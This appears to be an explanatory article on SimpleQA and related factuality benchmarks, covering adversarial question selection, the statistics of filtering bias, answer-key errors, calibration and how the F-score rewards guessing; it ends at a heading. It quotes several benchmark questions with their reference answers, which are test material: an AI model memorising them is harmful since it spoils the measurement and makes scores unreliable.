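# SimpleQA and other short-answer factuality benchmarks built from questions that models got wrong

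## How SimpleQA was built and how it is graded

OpenAI released SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge for language models, in October 2024. It consists of 4,326 short questions, each with one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number. One example is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). The test measures how many questions a model answers correctly and how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

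Language models sometimes make false or unsupported statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Counting them in ordinary output is slow because a long response can contain dozens of separate claims. To avoid this problem, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, with questions that each ask for one fact. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether accuracy on single facts carries over to answers several paragraphs long.

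SimpleQA differs from older quiz sets in how OpenAI chose the questions. The question writers could see how OpenAI's own models answered, and they discarded questions that the models did too well on. This kept the test hard, but it also made the questions a biased sample of what one might ask. The degree of bias depends on the exact rule for discarding questions.

### TriviaQA and Natural Questions

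Two older sets had served the same purpose. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) gathered about 95,000 questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) used real Google search queries, with answers that annotators marked on Wikipedia pages. Neither used a model's failures to pick questions. Both were built for reading comprehension, in which the system receives documents and has to find the answer in them. TriviaQA looked hard at the time, since the best system that Joshi and colleagues tried got 40% right, while a person with the same documents got about 80%.

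In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) then tested models without the documents, so the models could answer only from what they had stored in training. They compared this to a closed-book exam, and the term "closed-book" is still used. Their best model scored 61.6% on TriviaQA's test set and 35.2% on Natural Questions.

By 2023, models had little room left to improve on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), Wang, Cheng and colleagues put 1,938 questions from TriviaQA and 3,020 from Natural Questions to GPT-4 and judged the answers by hand. They counted 90.2% of its TriviaQA answers and 78.8% of its Natural Questions answers as correct. The real room for improvement was probably even smaller, because they knowingly kept some factually wrong reference answers and graded against them.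 In *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), the post that announced the new test, OpenAI described both older sets as saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to separate good models from one another.

The older sets also had a grading problem. Researchers usually scored them by string matching, which counts an answer as right only if it exactly matches a listed answer or, for long responses, contains one. By that method GPT-4 would have scored 82.1% and 61.8% in Wang and colleagues' study, and the Natural Questions score would have been 17 points too low. Roberts and colleagues had earlier read 150 Natural Questions answers that the automatic procedure had marked wrong, and found that only 62% were truly wrong. In the rest, the model had phrased the answer differently or given a good answer that the annotators had not listed, or the question made no sense without a date or an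 article. For example, their model was marked wrong for naming a launch pad at Kennedy Space Center when asked where the US launches space shuttles from, because the listed answer was "florida".

SimpleQA addresses this in two ways. It uses questions written to have only one answer, and it replaces string matching with a language model that judges whether two answers mean the same thing. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) had already reported that a prompted model can reasonably stand in for a human judge, though it has weaknesses on long answers.

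### Writing a question

OpenAI hired people, whom it calls AI trainers, to browse the web and write questions with answers. Wei and colleagues gave these writers a list of conditions to meet.

Each question had to have a single, indisputable answer, which mostly meant specifying the kind of answer expected. For example, writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right. They had to ask "which city" or "which company" instead. Similarly, they had to ask "what year" or "what date" rather than "when".

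The answer also had to stay the same over time. For example, a question about a character's partner in a running television series had to specify the season. Writers could not simply add "as of 2023" to a question, because Wei and colleagues thought this would make the set contrived. But the answer had to be findable as of 31 December 2023, so that the comparison would be fair between models whose training data ran up to that date or later. Finally, the writer had to supply a link to a web page that supported the answer.

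OpenAI used ChatGPT to check the draft questions for rule violations, such as a missing unit or a second possible answer, and sent questions with violations back for revision. ChatGPT also corrected the grammar.

The resulting questions are narrow. One asks for the day, month and year in which Carrie Underwood's album "Cry Pretty" was certified Gold (October 23, 2018). Another asks which US television station first aired a Canadian reality series (KVOS-TV). ChatGPT classified 32.8% of the answers as dates, 24.1% as people, 15.3% as numbers and 9.9% as places. The largest topics are science and technology (858 questions), politics (709) and art (550). The conditions themselves may push writers towards exact dates and obscure records, where there is only one answer, but Wei and colleagues do not separate that effect from the effect of selecting for difficulty.

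### The selection rule

While composing a question, the writer looked at four responses to it from OpenAI models and marked each as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The writer could continue with the question only if at least one response was incorrect, and otherwise had to start a new one.

For most of the process, all four completions came from versions of GPT-4 with different release dates. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one of them with GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model. A question could then qualify if only GPT-3.5 answered it incorrectly. Wei and colleagues wanted this because slightly easier questions would give some signal about smaller models' performance.

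SimpleQA selected its questions by testing them on a set of filter models. A question stayed only if at least one of four completions was wrong, so it could pass even if the other three were right. This rule is weaker than "GPT-4 got it wrong", which is how people often summarise it. Refusals did not count as failures, so a question was excluded if all four completions said "I don't know". The question's writer marked the completions against their own answer before anyone else had checked it.

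OpenAI's two accounts of the rule differ slightly. According to its announcement, "most questions had to induce hallucinations from either GPT-4o or GPT-3.5". The paper's description of the data omits both GPT-4o and the word "most", although Wei and colleagues later say they created the questions to be hard for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was probably one of the GPT-4 versions whose answers the writers saw, at least part of the time. Wei and colleagues also do not report how many drafts the writers threw away, or how many of the surviving questions had produced one wrong completion and how many had produced four, so an outsider cannot work out directly how severe the selection was.

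The scores are consistent with the weak reading. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the finished set correctly in Wei and colleagues' table. In *simple-evals*, the public code OpenAI uses to run the test, three versions of GPT-4o score between 38.8% and 40.1%, and a GPT-4 Turbo model from April 2024 scores 24.2%. If OpenAI had kept only questions that every filter model failed, its GPT-4 versions should have scored close to zero, apart from random variation between runs.

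Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's models to check that the questions were not hard only for OpenAI's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and Claude 3 Opus 23.5%, so the questions were not easy for a competitor's models with similar knowledge. These results can't rule out a smaller disadvantage for the models used to filter the questions, because nobody knows what those models would have scored on questions chosen without them.

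### Collection and filtering

Before 2024, researchers were already selecting questions that models got wrong. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways to do this. In adversarial filtering, researchers run a model over existing questions and drop those it answers correctly. In adversarial collection, people write the questions while they can see the model's answers. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) describes adversarial collection as a process in which a workforce interacts with a model in real time and tries to make it fail.

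SimpleQA uses a mild form of adversarial collection. Bartolo and colleagues used a stricter one. A worker read a passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer in the text. One model then answered the same question, and if its answer overlapped with the worker's by more than 40% on a word-matching score, the worker had to try again. Only questions that this one model failed went into the set. Workers succeeded 59.4% of the time against BiDAF, the weakest of the three models in the study, and 44.0% of the time against RoBERTa, the strongest.

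*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses AFLite, an algorithm that filters existing examples without human involvement. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of the examples, removes every example that enough of them predict correctly, and repeats this until few examples qualify for removal. Lin, Hilton and Evans used a simpler method for *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of questions on which people often hold false beliefs. They filtered 437 of its 817 questions against GPT-3.

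The difference matters because someone who watches a model fail on chart positions and succeed on capital cities will soon write more questions about chart positions. Filtering only removes questions that people have already written, so the model doesn't influence what they ask. Bartolo and colleagues found that when people wrote against a model, they asked fewer "when" and "how" questions and more "which", "where" and "why" questions, and fewer of the answers were dates and numbers. SimpleQA's writers had the same kind of feedback, but Wei and colleagues did not measure how they used it.

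### Checking the answers

A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the writer's answer. The second trainer also said whether the question had one indisputable answer and whether that answer would stay the same. OpenAI removed the question if either reply was no, or if a ChatGPT classifier classified the two trainers' answers as disagreeing.

The links supporting each answer, one from the question writer and one to three from the second trainer, also had to come from at least two different website domains. This guards against a mistake on a single site, but perhaps less well than it seems to, since one site can copy another, and Wikipedia is among the sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. After a third trainer answered a sample of 1,000 questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that around 3% of the benchmark's questions were faulty. Google has since published SimpleQA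 Verified. The documentation page *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* in Inspect Evals, a public library of model tests, describes it as a 1,000-question successor that addresses wrong labels, an uneven mix of topics and repetition.

### Three grades

OpenAI scores a model by giving the question, the reference answer and the model's response to a second language model, the grader, which returns one of three grades. Wei and colleagues illustrate the grades with a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

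| Grade | Condition | Example response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Contains the whole reference answer and contradicts none of it | "Wout Weghorst" |
| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge | "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" |
| Not attempted | Lacks the full reference answer but does not contradict it | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

Hedging does not change the grade. A right answer is still graded correct if the model adds that it isn't sure, and a wrong answer is graded incorrect even if the model offers it only as a possibility. The difference between an incorrect response and one graded "not attempted" can be small. In one of the grader's worked examples, the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children. The response "Malia" is graded incorrect, while a response that names Malia and says it isn't sure about the other daughter is graded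 not attempted.

Numbers must be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. If that answer is 120k, 124k is correct, 113k is incorrect, and "around 100k" counts as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the figure. The grader accepts misspelt names.

Wei and colleagues checked the grader informally by reading 300 graded responses, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with two of the grades. This suggests that the grader handles ordinary responses well, but a sample this size would not show much about rare and awkward ones.

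SimpleQA calculates three figures from the grades. Let c be the number of correct answers, i the number incorrect and n the number not attempted.

- Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, c / (c + i + n). Wei and colleagues call it "overall correct".
- Accuracy when attempted is the share answered correctly among the questions the model tried, c / (c + i). Their name for it is "correct given attempted".
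- The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two, which works out to 2c / (2c + 2i + n).

The F-score is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of its two parts, so a model cannot get a high score by answering three easy questions and declining the rest. However, the F-score still rewards guessing whenever the model is more than 50% sure of its answer.

Accuracy, accuracy when attempted and F-score can differ substantially when a model often abstains. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of the questions correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and abstained on 35.0%. Its accuracy when attempted is therefore 28.9 / 65.0, or 44.5%, and its F-score is 35.0. GPT-4o abstained on only 1.0%, so its scores are nearly the same, with accuracy of 38.2%, an F-score of 38.4, and accuracy when attempted of about 38.6%. (Wei and colleagues report 38.0 for the last of these, which doesn't match their own counts.)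 GPT-4o has the higher accuracy and F-score, but Claude is more often correct when it attempts an answer. Two published SimpleQA results are therefore comparable only if they use the same metric.

### Chinese SimpleQA

Other groups soon built similar benchmarks but did not always copy SimpleQA's selection rule. *Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024), from Alibaba, kept the three grades, the metrics and most of the conditions on questions, but replaced adversarial collection with adversarial filtering. A language model first wrote questions from Wikipedia and similar texts. The researchers then tested four models from four developers (GPT-4o, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-4-Plus) on them and discarded only the questions that all four answered correctly.

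Chinese SimpleQA and SimpleQA both kept a question if at least one of four attempts failed, but Chinese SimpleQA counted declining to answer as a failure, while SimpleQA required a wrong answer. Chinese SimpleQA also used four quite different models, so a question that only the weakest one missed would stay in, even if it was trivial for the other three. These differences may partly explain why GPT-4o scores 59.3% on Chinese SimpleQA and 38.2% on SimpleQA, though the questions differ in so many other ways that the comparison proves little.

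Wei and colleagues do not report how many questions their difficulty filter removed, but He and colleagues do. They started with 10,000 generated question-answer pairs, and the filter left about 6,310. Automatic checks of the rules and the answers removed another 2,840, and human review reduced the set to its final 3,000. These counts suggest that the filter ran before most of the checking, so it could have marked a model wrong for disagreeing with an incorrect reference answer.

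### With and without search

SimpleQA can be run with or without web search. OpenAI tested its models without browsing when it launched the benchmark, and according to a footnote in its public code, two later models, o3 and o4-mini, also ran without tools. But a question could enter the set only if people had found web pages that support its answer. A model with a search engine can look for those pages, and the test then mainly measures whether it can find and read them.

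He and colleagues also tested models on the Chinese set with Google search, letting them answer from the results. Without search, GPT-4o's F-score was 42.4 points higher than that of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with about three billion parameters. With search, the gap shrank to 9.3 points, and nearly every model that could search did better than GPT-4o without it.

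## The statistics of keeping only questions a model got wrong

Simple probability shows how far a selection rule can bias a score. Language models normally generate text partly at random, so a model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. For each question, p is the chance that the filter model, the one used to select the questions, answers correctly on any one attempt. If p is 0.95, the model gets the question right about 95 times in 100.

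### Three selection rules

The chance of keeping a question depends on p and on the rule.

- One attempt, which must be wrong. The chance of keeping the question is 1 − p.
- Four attempts, of which at least one must be wrong. The rule drops the question only if all four attempts are right, which happens with probability p × p × p × p, so the chance of keeping it is 1 − p⁴.
- One attempt from each of m models, all of which must be wrong. The chance is (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ), where p₁ belongs to the first model, p₂ to the second, and so on.

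SimpleQA used a version of the one-wrong-in-four rule. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, used a stricter one. A short-answer question went on to human review only if several leading models all got it wrong.

The rules differ most in how often they keep easy questions. A question with p = 0.95 has a 5% chance of being kept after a single attempt and an 18.5% chance under the one-wrong-in-four rule. If four models each have p = 0.95, the chance that all four fail is about six in a million.

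### A worked example

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 questions, the filter model has p = 0.95 on 400, p = 0.5 on 300 and p = 0.05 on 300, so it scores 54.5% on average. The table gives the average number of questions each rule keeps and the score the filter model gets when asked those questions again. The last column assumes that four models share the same p on each question.

| | Whole pool | One wrong in four | One attempt, wrong | Four models, all wrong |
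|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions (p = 0.95) | 400 | 74 | 20 | 0 |
| Middling questions (p = 0.5) | 300 | 281 | 150 | 19 |
| Hard questions (p = 0.05) | 300 | 300 | 285 | 244 |
| Total | 1,000 | 655 | 455 | 263 |
| Filter model's score, asked afresh | 54.5% | 34.5% | 23.8% | 8.2% |

For example, the one-attempt rule keeps 20 easy questions, 150 medium ones and 285 hard ones. The model now gets 19 of the easy questions right, 75 of the medium ones and about 14 of the hard ones, for a total of about 108 out of 455, or 23.8%.

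Suppose a second model also scores 54.5% on the pool, but which questions it answers correctly is unrelated to which ones the filter model answers correctly. For the second model, the filter removes questions at random, so it still scores 54.5% on each of these sets. The two models are equally able, yet their scores differ by 20 points on the one-wrong-in-four set and by almost 31 points on the one-attempt set. An unrelated model that scored only 40% on the pool would outscore the filter model on both sets.

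For the one-attempt rule there is a short formula for the size of the fall. Let μ be the average of p over the pool and σ² its variance, which measures how much p differs between questions. The rule keeps a share 1 − μ of the questions. The average of p(1 − p), the chance that the model fails a question once and then gets it right, is μ − μ² − σ². Dividing this by 1 − μ gives the new score:

μ − σ² / (1 − μ)

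In the example pool, σ² is about 0.140, so the filter lowers the score by 0.140 / 0.455, or about 31 points. If every question had the same p, the variance would be zero and the filter wouldn't lower the score, however many questions it removed. The bias therefore arises because the filter separates questions the model knows from ones it doesn't.

### Regression to the mean

The filter model got all 455 questions wrong on the attempt that decided which questions to keep. When the same model, unchanged, is asked them again, it gets 23.8% right, because some of its earlier failures were bad luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When cases are selected for an extreme result that was partly luck, the next result will usually be less extreme.

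The effect is smaller under the one-wrong-in-four rule, because the kept questions include many that the model mostly got right. On these questions, the model in the example would average 30.6% across the four original attempts and 34.5% on a fresh attempt, a rise of about four points.

Phan and colleagues saw this effect. Their filter was meant to remove every question that existing models could answer, yet the eight models in their results table scored between 2.7% and 13.4%. They attribute the non-zero scores to noise in the models' answers, and warn that small rises near zero are not strong evidence of progress. Noise is probably only part of the explanation, because they also tested models that they hadn't used for filtering, and these may have known some of the answers.

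Even a model that repeats its mistakes exactly can stop making some of them after it is retrained. Bartolo and colleagues used a single model to filter reading-comprehension questions, and that model scored exactly zero on the resulting set. They then retrained it on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The retrained copies did not reliably score as low. So if a developer's next model does better on a set that its previous model filtered, the developer should first check how much the score would have risen from retraining the previous model.

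### Why related models also lose points

Real models partly resemble the filter model, since they learn from overlapping text and tend to find the same obscure questions hard. If q is another model's chance of answering a question correctly, filtering by one failed attempt lowers that model's score by the covariance of p and q, divided by 1 − μ. Covariance measures how much the two models' chances of success rise and fall together across questions. If the other model has the same average and variance as the filter model, and the correlation between them is 0.5, its score falls half as much as the filter model's. In the worked pool it would drop about 15 points, to 39.1%.

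Several studies of multiple-choice tests suggest that models' errors are often correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, versus 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, since two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error when the key is wrong.

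On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. The models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. All 15 models failed on 1.6% of the questions. The best model was wrong 9.5% of the time. Even if the other 14 had each been wrong half the time, all 15 would have failed together on fewer than one question in 100,000 if their failures had been independent.

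The formula for the all-models-wrong rule multiplies the models' chances of failing question by question, which gives a different answer from multiplying their average failure rates. In the worked pool, each model is wrong 45.5% of the time, so multiplying the four averages would give a filter that keeps about 4% of the questions. The filter keeps 26%, because the same questions are hard for all four models. Adding more models to a filter therefore removes fewer questions than multiplying the averages would imply, and the questions that remain are those on which the models' weaknesses overlap.

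Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested more directly whether a model that resembles the filter model loses more accuracy. He took 11,990 multiple-choice questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges and showed Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, only the answer options. He did this eight times per question, with the options in random order, and dropped any question that Haiku got right at least five times. On the 8,128 questions left, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing. It tended to pick the same options each time, and the filter had kept the questions where it tended to pick a wrong one.

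Ovcharov then gave twelve other models the same task. The more often a model's picks agreed with Haiku's, the further its score fell from the dropped items to the kept ones, with a correlation of 0.892. Much of that correlation came from one model that chose option A 92% of the time and so hardly responded to the options. Without it, the correlation was 0.577, which is only moderate evidence with eleven models. Among those eleven, GPT-5.6 agreed with Haiku least and its score fell least. The task tests preferences among options rather than recall of facts, but the selection mechanism is the same as in the factuality benchmarks.

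### Fixed false beliefs and calibration

So far p has stood for two different things. A single question may have p = 0.5 because the model switches between a right and a wrong answer from one attempt to the next. Or p = 0.5 may be the average over a group of similar questions, half of which the model always gets right and half of which it always gets wrong. Each question in that group has a p of 0 or 1, so a second attempt gives the same result as the first.

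*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these firm mistakes self-consistent errors. It counts an error as self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 more answers drawn at random all mean the same thing and are wrong. These errors do not regress to the mean. If all the errors in the worked pool were of this kind, the model would always answer 545 questions correctly and the other 455 incorrectly. The one-attempt rule and the one-wrong-in-four rule would then keep the same 455 questions, and the model would score zero on them every time.

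Fixed errors also affect measurements of calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence in each answer and gets 90 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If its errors are fixed, the filter keeps only the 10 questions it got wrong. When researchers test the model on those 10, it again states 90% confidence and gets them all wrong. It looks badly overconfident, although it is perfectly calibrated on the full set of 100.

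Errors due to sampling luck don't make a model look overconfident on the filtered set. If the model has a 90% chance of answering each of the 100 questions correctly, the filter keeps the 10 or so that it missed. On a new attempt it gets about 9 of those right, so its 90% confidence is still accurate. Apparent overconfidence on a filtered set therefore depends on how many of the filter model's errors recur on every attempt, and on how many of them the tested model shares.

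Phan and colleagues reported calibration errors of 73% to 89% for the eight models in their table, and read them as a sign that the models confabulate instead of recognising when a question is beyond them. Selection could account for some of this error. Suppose a model states 95%, 50% and 5% confidence on the three groups in the worked pool, is right at exactly those rates, and gets the same questions wrong every time. On the 455 questions that survive the filter, its average stated confidence would be 23.8% and its accuracy zero. Its root-mean-square calibration error, the kind of measure Phan and colleagues used, would be about 35%. This is well below 73%, but a pool with more high-confidence answers would give a larger figure. Separating real overconfidence from the effect of selection would require the same models' stated confidence on the questions that the filter rejected.

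The evidence from SimpleQA is mixed. Wei and colleagues asked models to state a percentage confidence with each answer, and the stated confidence was consistently higher than the models' accuracy. They also asked each question 100 times and checked whether a model's most frequent answer was right about as often as it appeared. This was roughly true for o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model. If the set had contained many questions that o1-preview consistently got wrong, the answers it gave nearly every time would have been wrong much more often. But o1-preview is not listed among the models whose answers the question writers saw, so this result doesn't rule out a larger distortion for the GPT-4 versions used for filtering.

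### How selection concentrates key errors

A filter that keeps a model's failures also keeps questions that the model answered correctly but whose answer key is wrong. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once we have seen its effect, shows how many. Let e be the share of questions in the pool with a key error, and let a be the filter model's accuracy on the sound questions. Assume that a wrong key always causes the model's answer to be marked wrong. Out of the whole pool, a share e is marked wrong because of the key, and a share (1 − e)(1 − a) because the model really was wrong. The share of key errors among the questions that survive a one-attempt filter is therefore

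e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

Suppose that 3% of the answer keys are wrong. If the filter model is right on 40% of sound questions, key errors make up 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.582), or 4.9%, of the filtered set. If it is right on 90%, they make up 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.097), or 23.6%. At 99%, they make up about three quarters. The share rises because a better model fails fewer sound questions, while the number of wrong keys in the filtered set stays the same.

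Keeping questions that the model misses at least once in four attempts can raise the share of wrong answer keys much less than filtering on one attempt. If the model has a 90% chance of answering each sound question correctly, independently on each attempt, 34% of sound questions are kept, and questions with wrong keys make up 8.3% of the set. If it always misses the same 10% of sound questions, the extra attempts change nothing and the share is 23.6% again.

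These figures describe a set before anyone checks the answers. Wei and colleagues estimated that 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, but they measured this on the finished set, after OpenAI's checks. Putting that 3% into the formula therefore wouldn't show that 4.9% of SimpleQA's keys are wrong. The formula shows that a checker has more errors to find per question in a filtered set than in the original pool.

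The same formula applies whenever someone reviews a model's answers that were marked wrong, even if nobody filtered the question set. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) describes such an audit of the original MMLongBench-Doc, which has 1,082 questions about long PDF documents. Zhang looked at questions that a document-reading system had answered confidently but scored zero on, and found that in a meaningful fraction of cases the system's answer was right, or at least as defensible as the key. Zhang changed 106 annotations. In 26 of these cases, the question was sound but the recorded answer was wrong. For example, the key gave the change in Amazon's return allowance from 2016 to 2017 as 60.3%, but the allowance had fallen by 60.3%. The other corrections mostly concerned ambiguous or faulty questions and incomplete answers.

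Zhang says that annotation errors concentrate among these confident failures. The Bayes calculation gives good reason to expect this, but the audit can't confirm it because he did not check a random sample for comparison. He also works for a vendor, PageIndex, which may have an interest in showing that such systems are right more often than the old key indicated. But in about 95 cases where a capable system disagreed with the key, he left the question unchanged because he could not prove the key wrong.

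Some independent evidence supports this. Phang and colleagues used models to filter questions that five people had each labelled. The labellers agreed less on the surviving questions than on those that the filter removed at once, and their agreement fell further as the filter model got stronger. The formula predicts this pattern, although people can also disagree about a question whose key is correct. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found 16 incorrect or unphysical reference answers among 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam that it reviewed closely. Without a comparable review of the rejected questions, nobody can tell how much the filter concentrated these errors.

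Errors in the answer key can also make a model look overconfident, because its confident correct answers are marked wrong. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) repaired faulty questions and answers they found in Humanity's Last Exam and tested models on these items before and after the repairs. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28. Some of the improvement may be due to models having helped identify suspicious items and suggest repairs, but human experts made the final decisions, and the change is large.

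### What happens if the assumptions fail

The calculations make four assumptions, none of which holds exactly for SimpleQA: each question has a stable p, attempts are independent, people wrote the questions in the pool without seeing the model's answers, and every attempt is either right or wrong.

The formula 1 − p⁴, where p is the chance of a correct answer, treats abstentions as failures, but SimpleQA's rule counted only wrong answers. If w is the chance of a wrong answer on one attempt, the chance of keeping the question is 1 − (1 − w)⁴. The two formulas give nearly the same result for a model that almost always answers. If the model often abstains, the filter keeps fewer of the questions it doesn't know, so a larger share of the kept questions are ones where it is mistaken.

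Independence can fail in two ways. First, the four attempts at one question may be more alike than separate draws would be, as they are when the model has a fixed false belief. The one-wrong-in-four rule then behaves more like the one-attempt rule, and the bias grows. Second, attempts at different questions may be correlated. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable tendency for a single model to get particular questions right or wrong together when answers were drawn independently, but did find one when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. This correlation makes the result of filtering vary more between runs but should not change its average much.

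SimpleQA's questions also didn't come from a fixed pool, because its question writers could favour the kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. If they did, the formulas understate the gap between the finished set and an ordinary set of questions, and the selection rule alone isn't enough to calculate it.

None of this changes the direction of the main bias. If a rule is less likely to keep questions that the filter model knows better, that model's average score on the kept questions cannot be higher than its average on the pool, and will normally be lower. The figures of 34.5% and 23.8% apply only to the invented pool. The effect on calibration is less robust, because it disappears if all the errors are due to luck.

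Filtering raises the share of key errors as long as the model is more likely to be marked wrong when the key is wrong than when it is sound. The share doesn't rise if the filter model can't answer any of the questions, because it then fails them all regardless of the key. The effect is also weaker if the model gives the same wrong answer as the key, which can happen when both draw on Wikipedia, or if a question has two defensible answers and the model sometimes gives the one in the key. If a model is right on 90% of sound questions but matches the faulty keys half the time, key errors make up about 13% of the filtered set instead of 23.6%.

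### What a filtered score can still measure

A filtered set can still rank models that are unrelated to the filter models. If one such model scores 60% on the pool and another 50%, the expected gap between them on the filtered set is still 10 points. Under the one-attempt rule, the expected gap also stays the same for models that are related to the filter model, as long as both have the same covariance with it, because both then lose the same number of points. Comparing two models from other developers is therefore safer than comparing one of them with the filter model, though Kim and colleagues' results suggest that accurate models from different companies may still share many of its errors.

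Progress on a filtered set is harder to interpret because the filter changes the mix of questions. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a benchmark as a distribution of questions over levels of difficulty, and points out that a real improvement at one level may hardly move the score if the benchmark has few questions there. In the worked pool, if a new model raises its accuracy on hard questions from 5% to 25%, it gains 6 points on the whole pool. It gains 12.5 points on the set of questions kept after one failed attempt, because hard questions make up 63% of that set. If it instead raises its accuracy on easy questions from 95% to 99%, it gains 1.6 points on the pool and less than 0.2 on the filtered set. That improvement removes four fifths of its errors on easy questions, which matters to anyone who mostly asks those.

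A hard set of questions also doesn't necessarily separate good models from bad ones. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) fitted a statistical model from educational testing to the answers of people and language models, to estimate each test-taker's skill and how sharply each question distinguishes between skill levels. On the measure of how sharply questions distinguish skill, TrickMe, an adversarial set of general-knowledge questions, scored 0.56, while another set scored 0.93. The language models did better than the people on a third set, Bamboogle.

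## How the scoring rule treats guesses and refusals

A model that isn't sure of an answer can guess or abstain. This choice rarely comes up on an easy question set. GPT-4 got about 90% of Wang and colleagues' TriviaQA questions right, so its handling of the other 10% could hardly change its score. GPT-4o got 38.2% of SimpleQA right, so the way the rule scores wrong answers relative to abstentions matters for more than 60% of the questions.

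Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. It has a 90% chance of being right on 20 of them, a 40% chance on 30 and a 10% chance on 50, and its confidence matches these chances. The table gives its average results under three policies. In the last column, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 and an abstention scores 0.

| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy | F-score | Points, if an error costs 1 |
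|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only the 20 surest | 18 | 2 | 18% | 30 | 16 |
| Answer the 50 surest | 30 | 20 | 30% | 40 | 10 |
| Answer everything | 35 | 65 | 35% | 35 | −30 |

The model's chance of getting each question right is the same in every row, but its accuracy nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom, and a different policy scores best under each scoring rule. The choice of policy affects accuracy much less on an easy test. If the model had a 95% chance of being right on 90 questions, a 40% chance on five and a 10% chance on five, answering only the 90 would give an accuracy of 85.5% and answering everything would give 88%. The gap is 2.5 points, compared with 17 on the hard test.

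### The confidence above which answering pays

Let q be the chance that the model's best guess is correct. Under plain accuracy, a correct guess raises the score, and a wrong guess scores the same as an abstention. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever q is above zero.

The F-score is 2c / (2c + 2i + n), where c, i and n are the numbers of correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. Let D be the denominator when the model leaves a particular question unanswered. If the model answers it instead, the question moves from n to either c or i, and D grows by 1 in both cases. The numerator grows by 2 if the answer is right, so by 2q on average. Answering pays if

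(2c + 2q) / (D + 1) > 2c / D

which simplifies to q > c / D. Since F = 2c / D, the threshold is F/2, half the model's current F-score.

A guess raises a model's expected F-score if its chance of being right is more than half that F-score, so the threshold never exceeds 50%. Wei and colleagues prove only this upper limit, and they credit the OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai with pointing out the incentive to guess. The actual threshold is usually far lower. It was 19.2% for GPT-4o, which had an F-score of 38.4, and 4.3% for GPT-4o mini, which had an F-score of 8.6. Selecting hard questions lowers F-scores and therefore the threshold, so the F-score discourages guessing least on the question sets where models are most often unsure.

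The same threshold applies to a group of questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F-score of 35.0, so guessing on every question it skipped would have raised its score if more than 17.5% of the guesses were right.

A fixed penalty avoids this problem. Wei and colleagues describe a score that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention, and deducts p points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability q of being correct earns q − p(1 − q) points on average, so answering beats abstaining when q is above p / (1 + p). A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. The threshold doesn't depend on the model's score on the other questions, but Wei and colleagues admit that the choice of p is somewhat arbitrary.

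These thresholds are for the true chance that the grader will accept the answer. Errors in the answer key lower that chance, even when the model knows the fact. Overconfidence leads a model to answer too often. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, a model that is 60% confident on questions it gets right 40% of the time will answer them and lose an average of 0.2 points per question. Wei and colleagues found that models consistently overstated their confidence, so this mistake is probably common.

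### SimpleQA's 2024 results with a penalty

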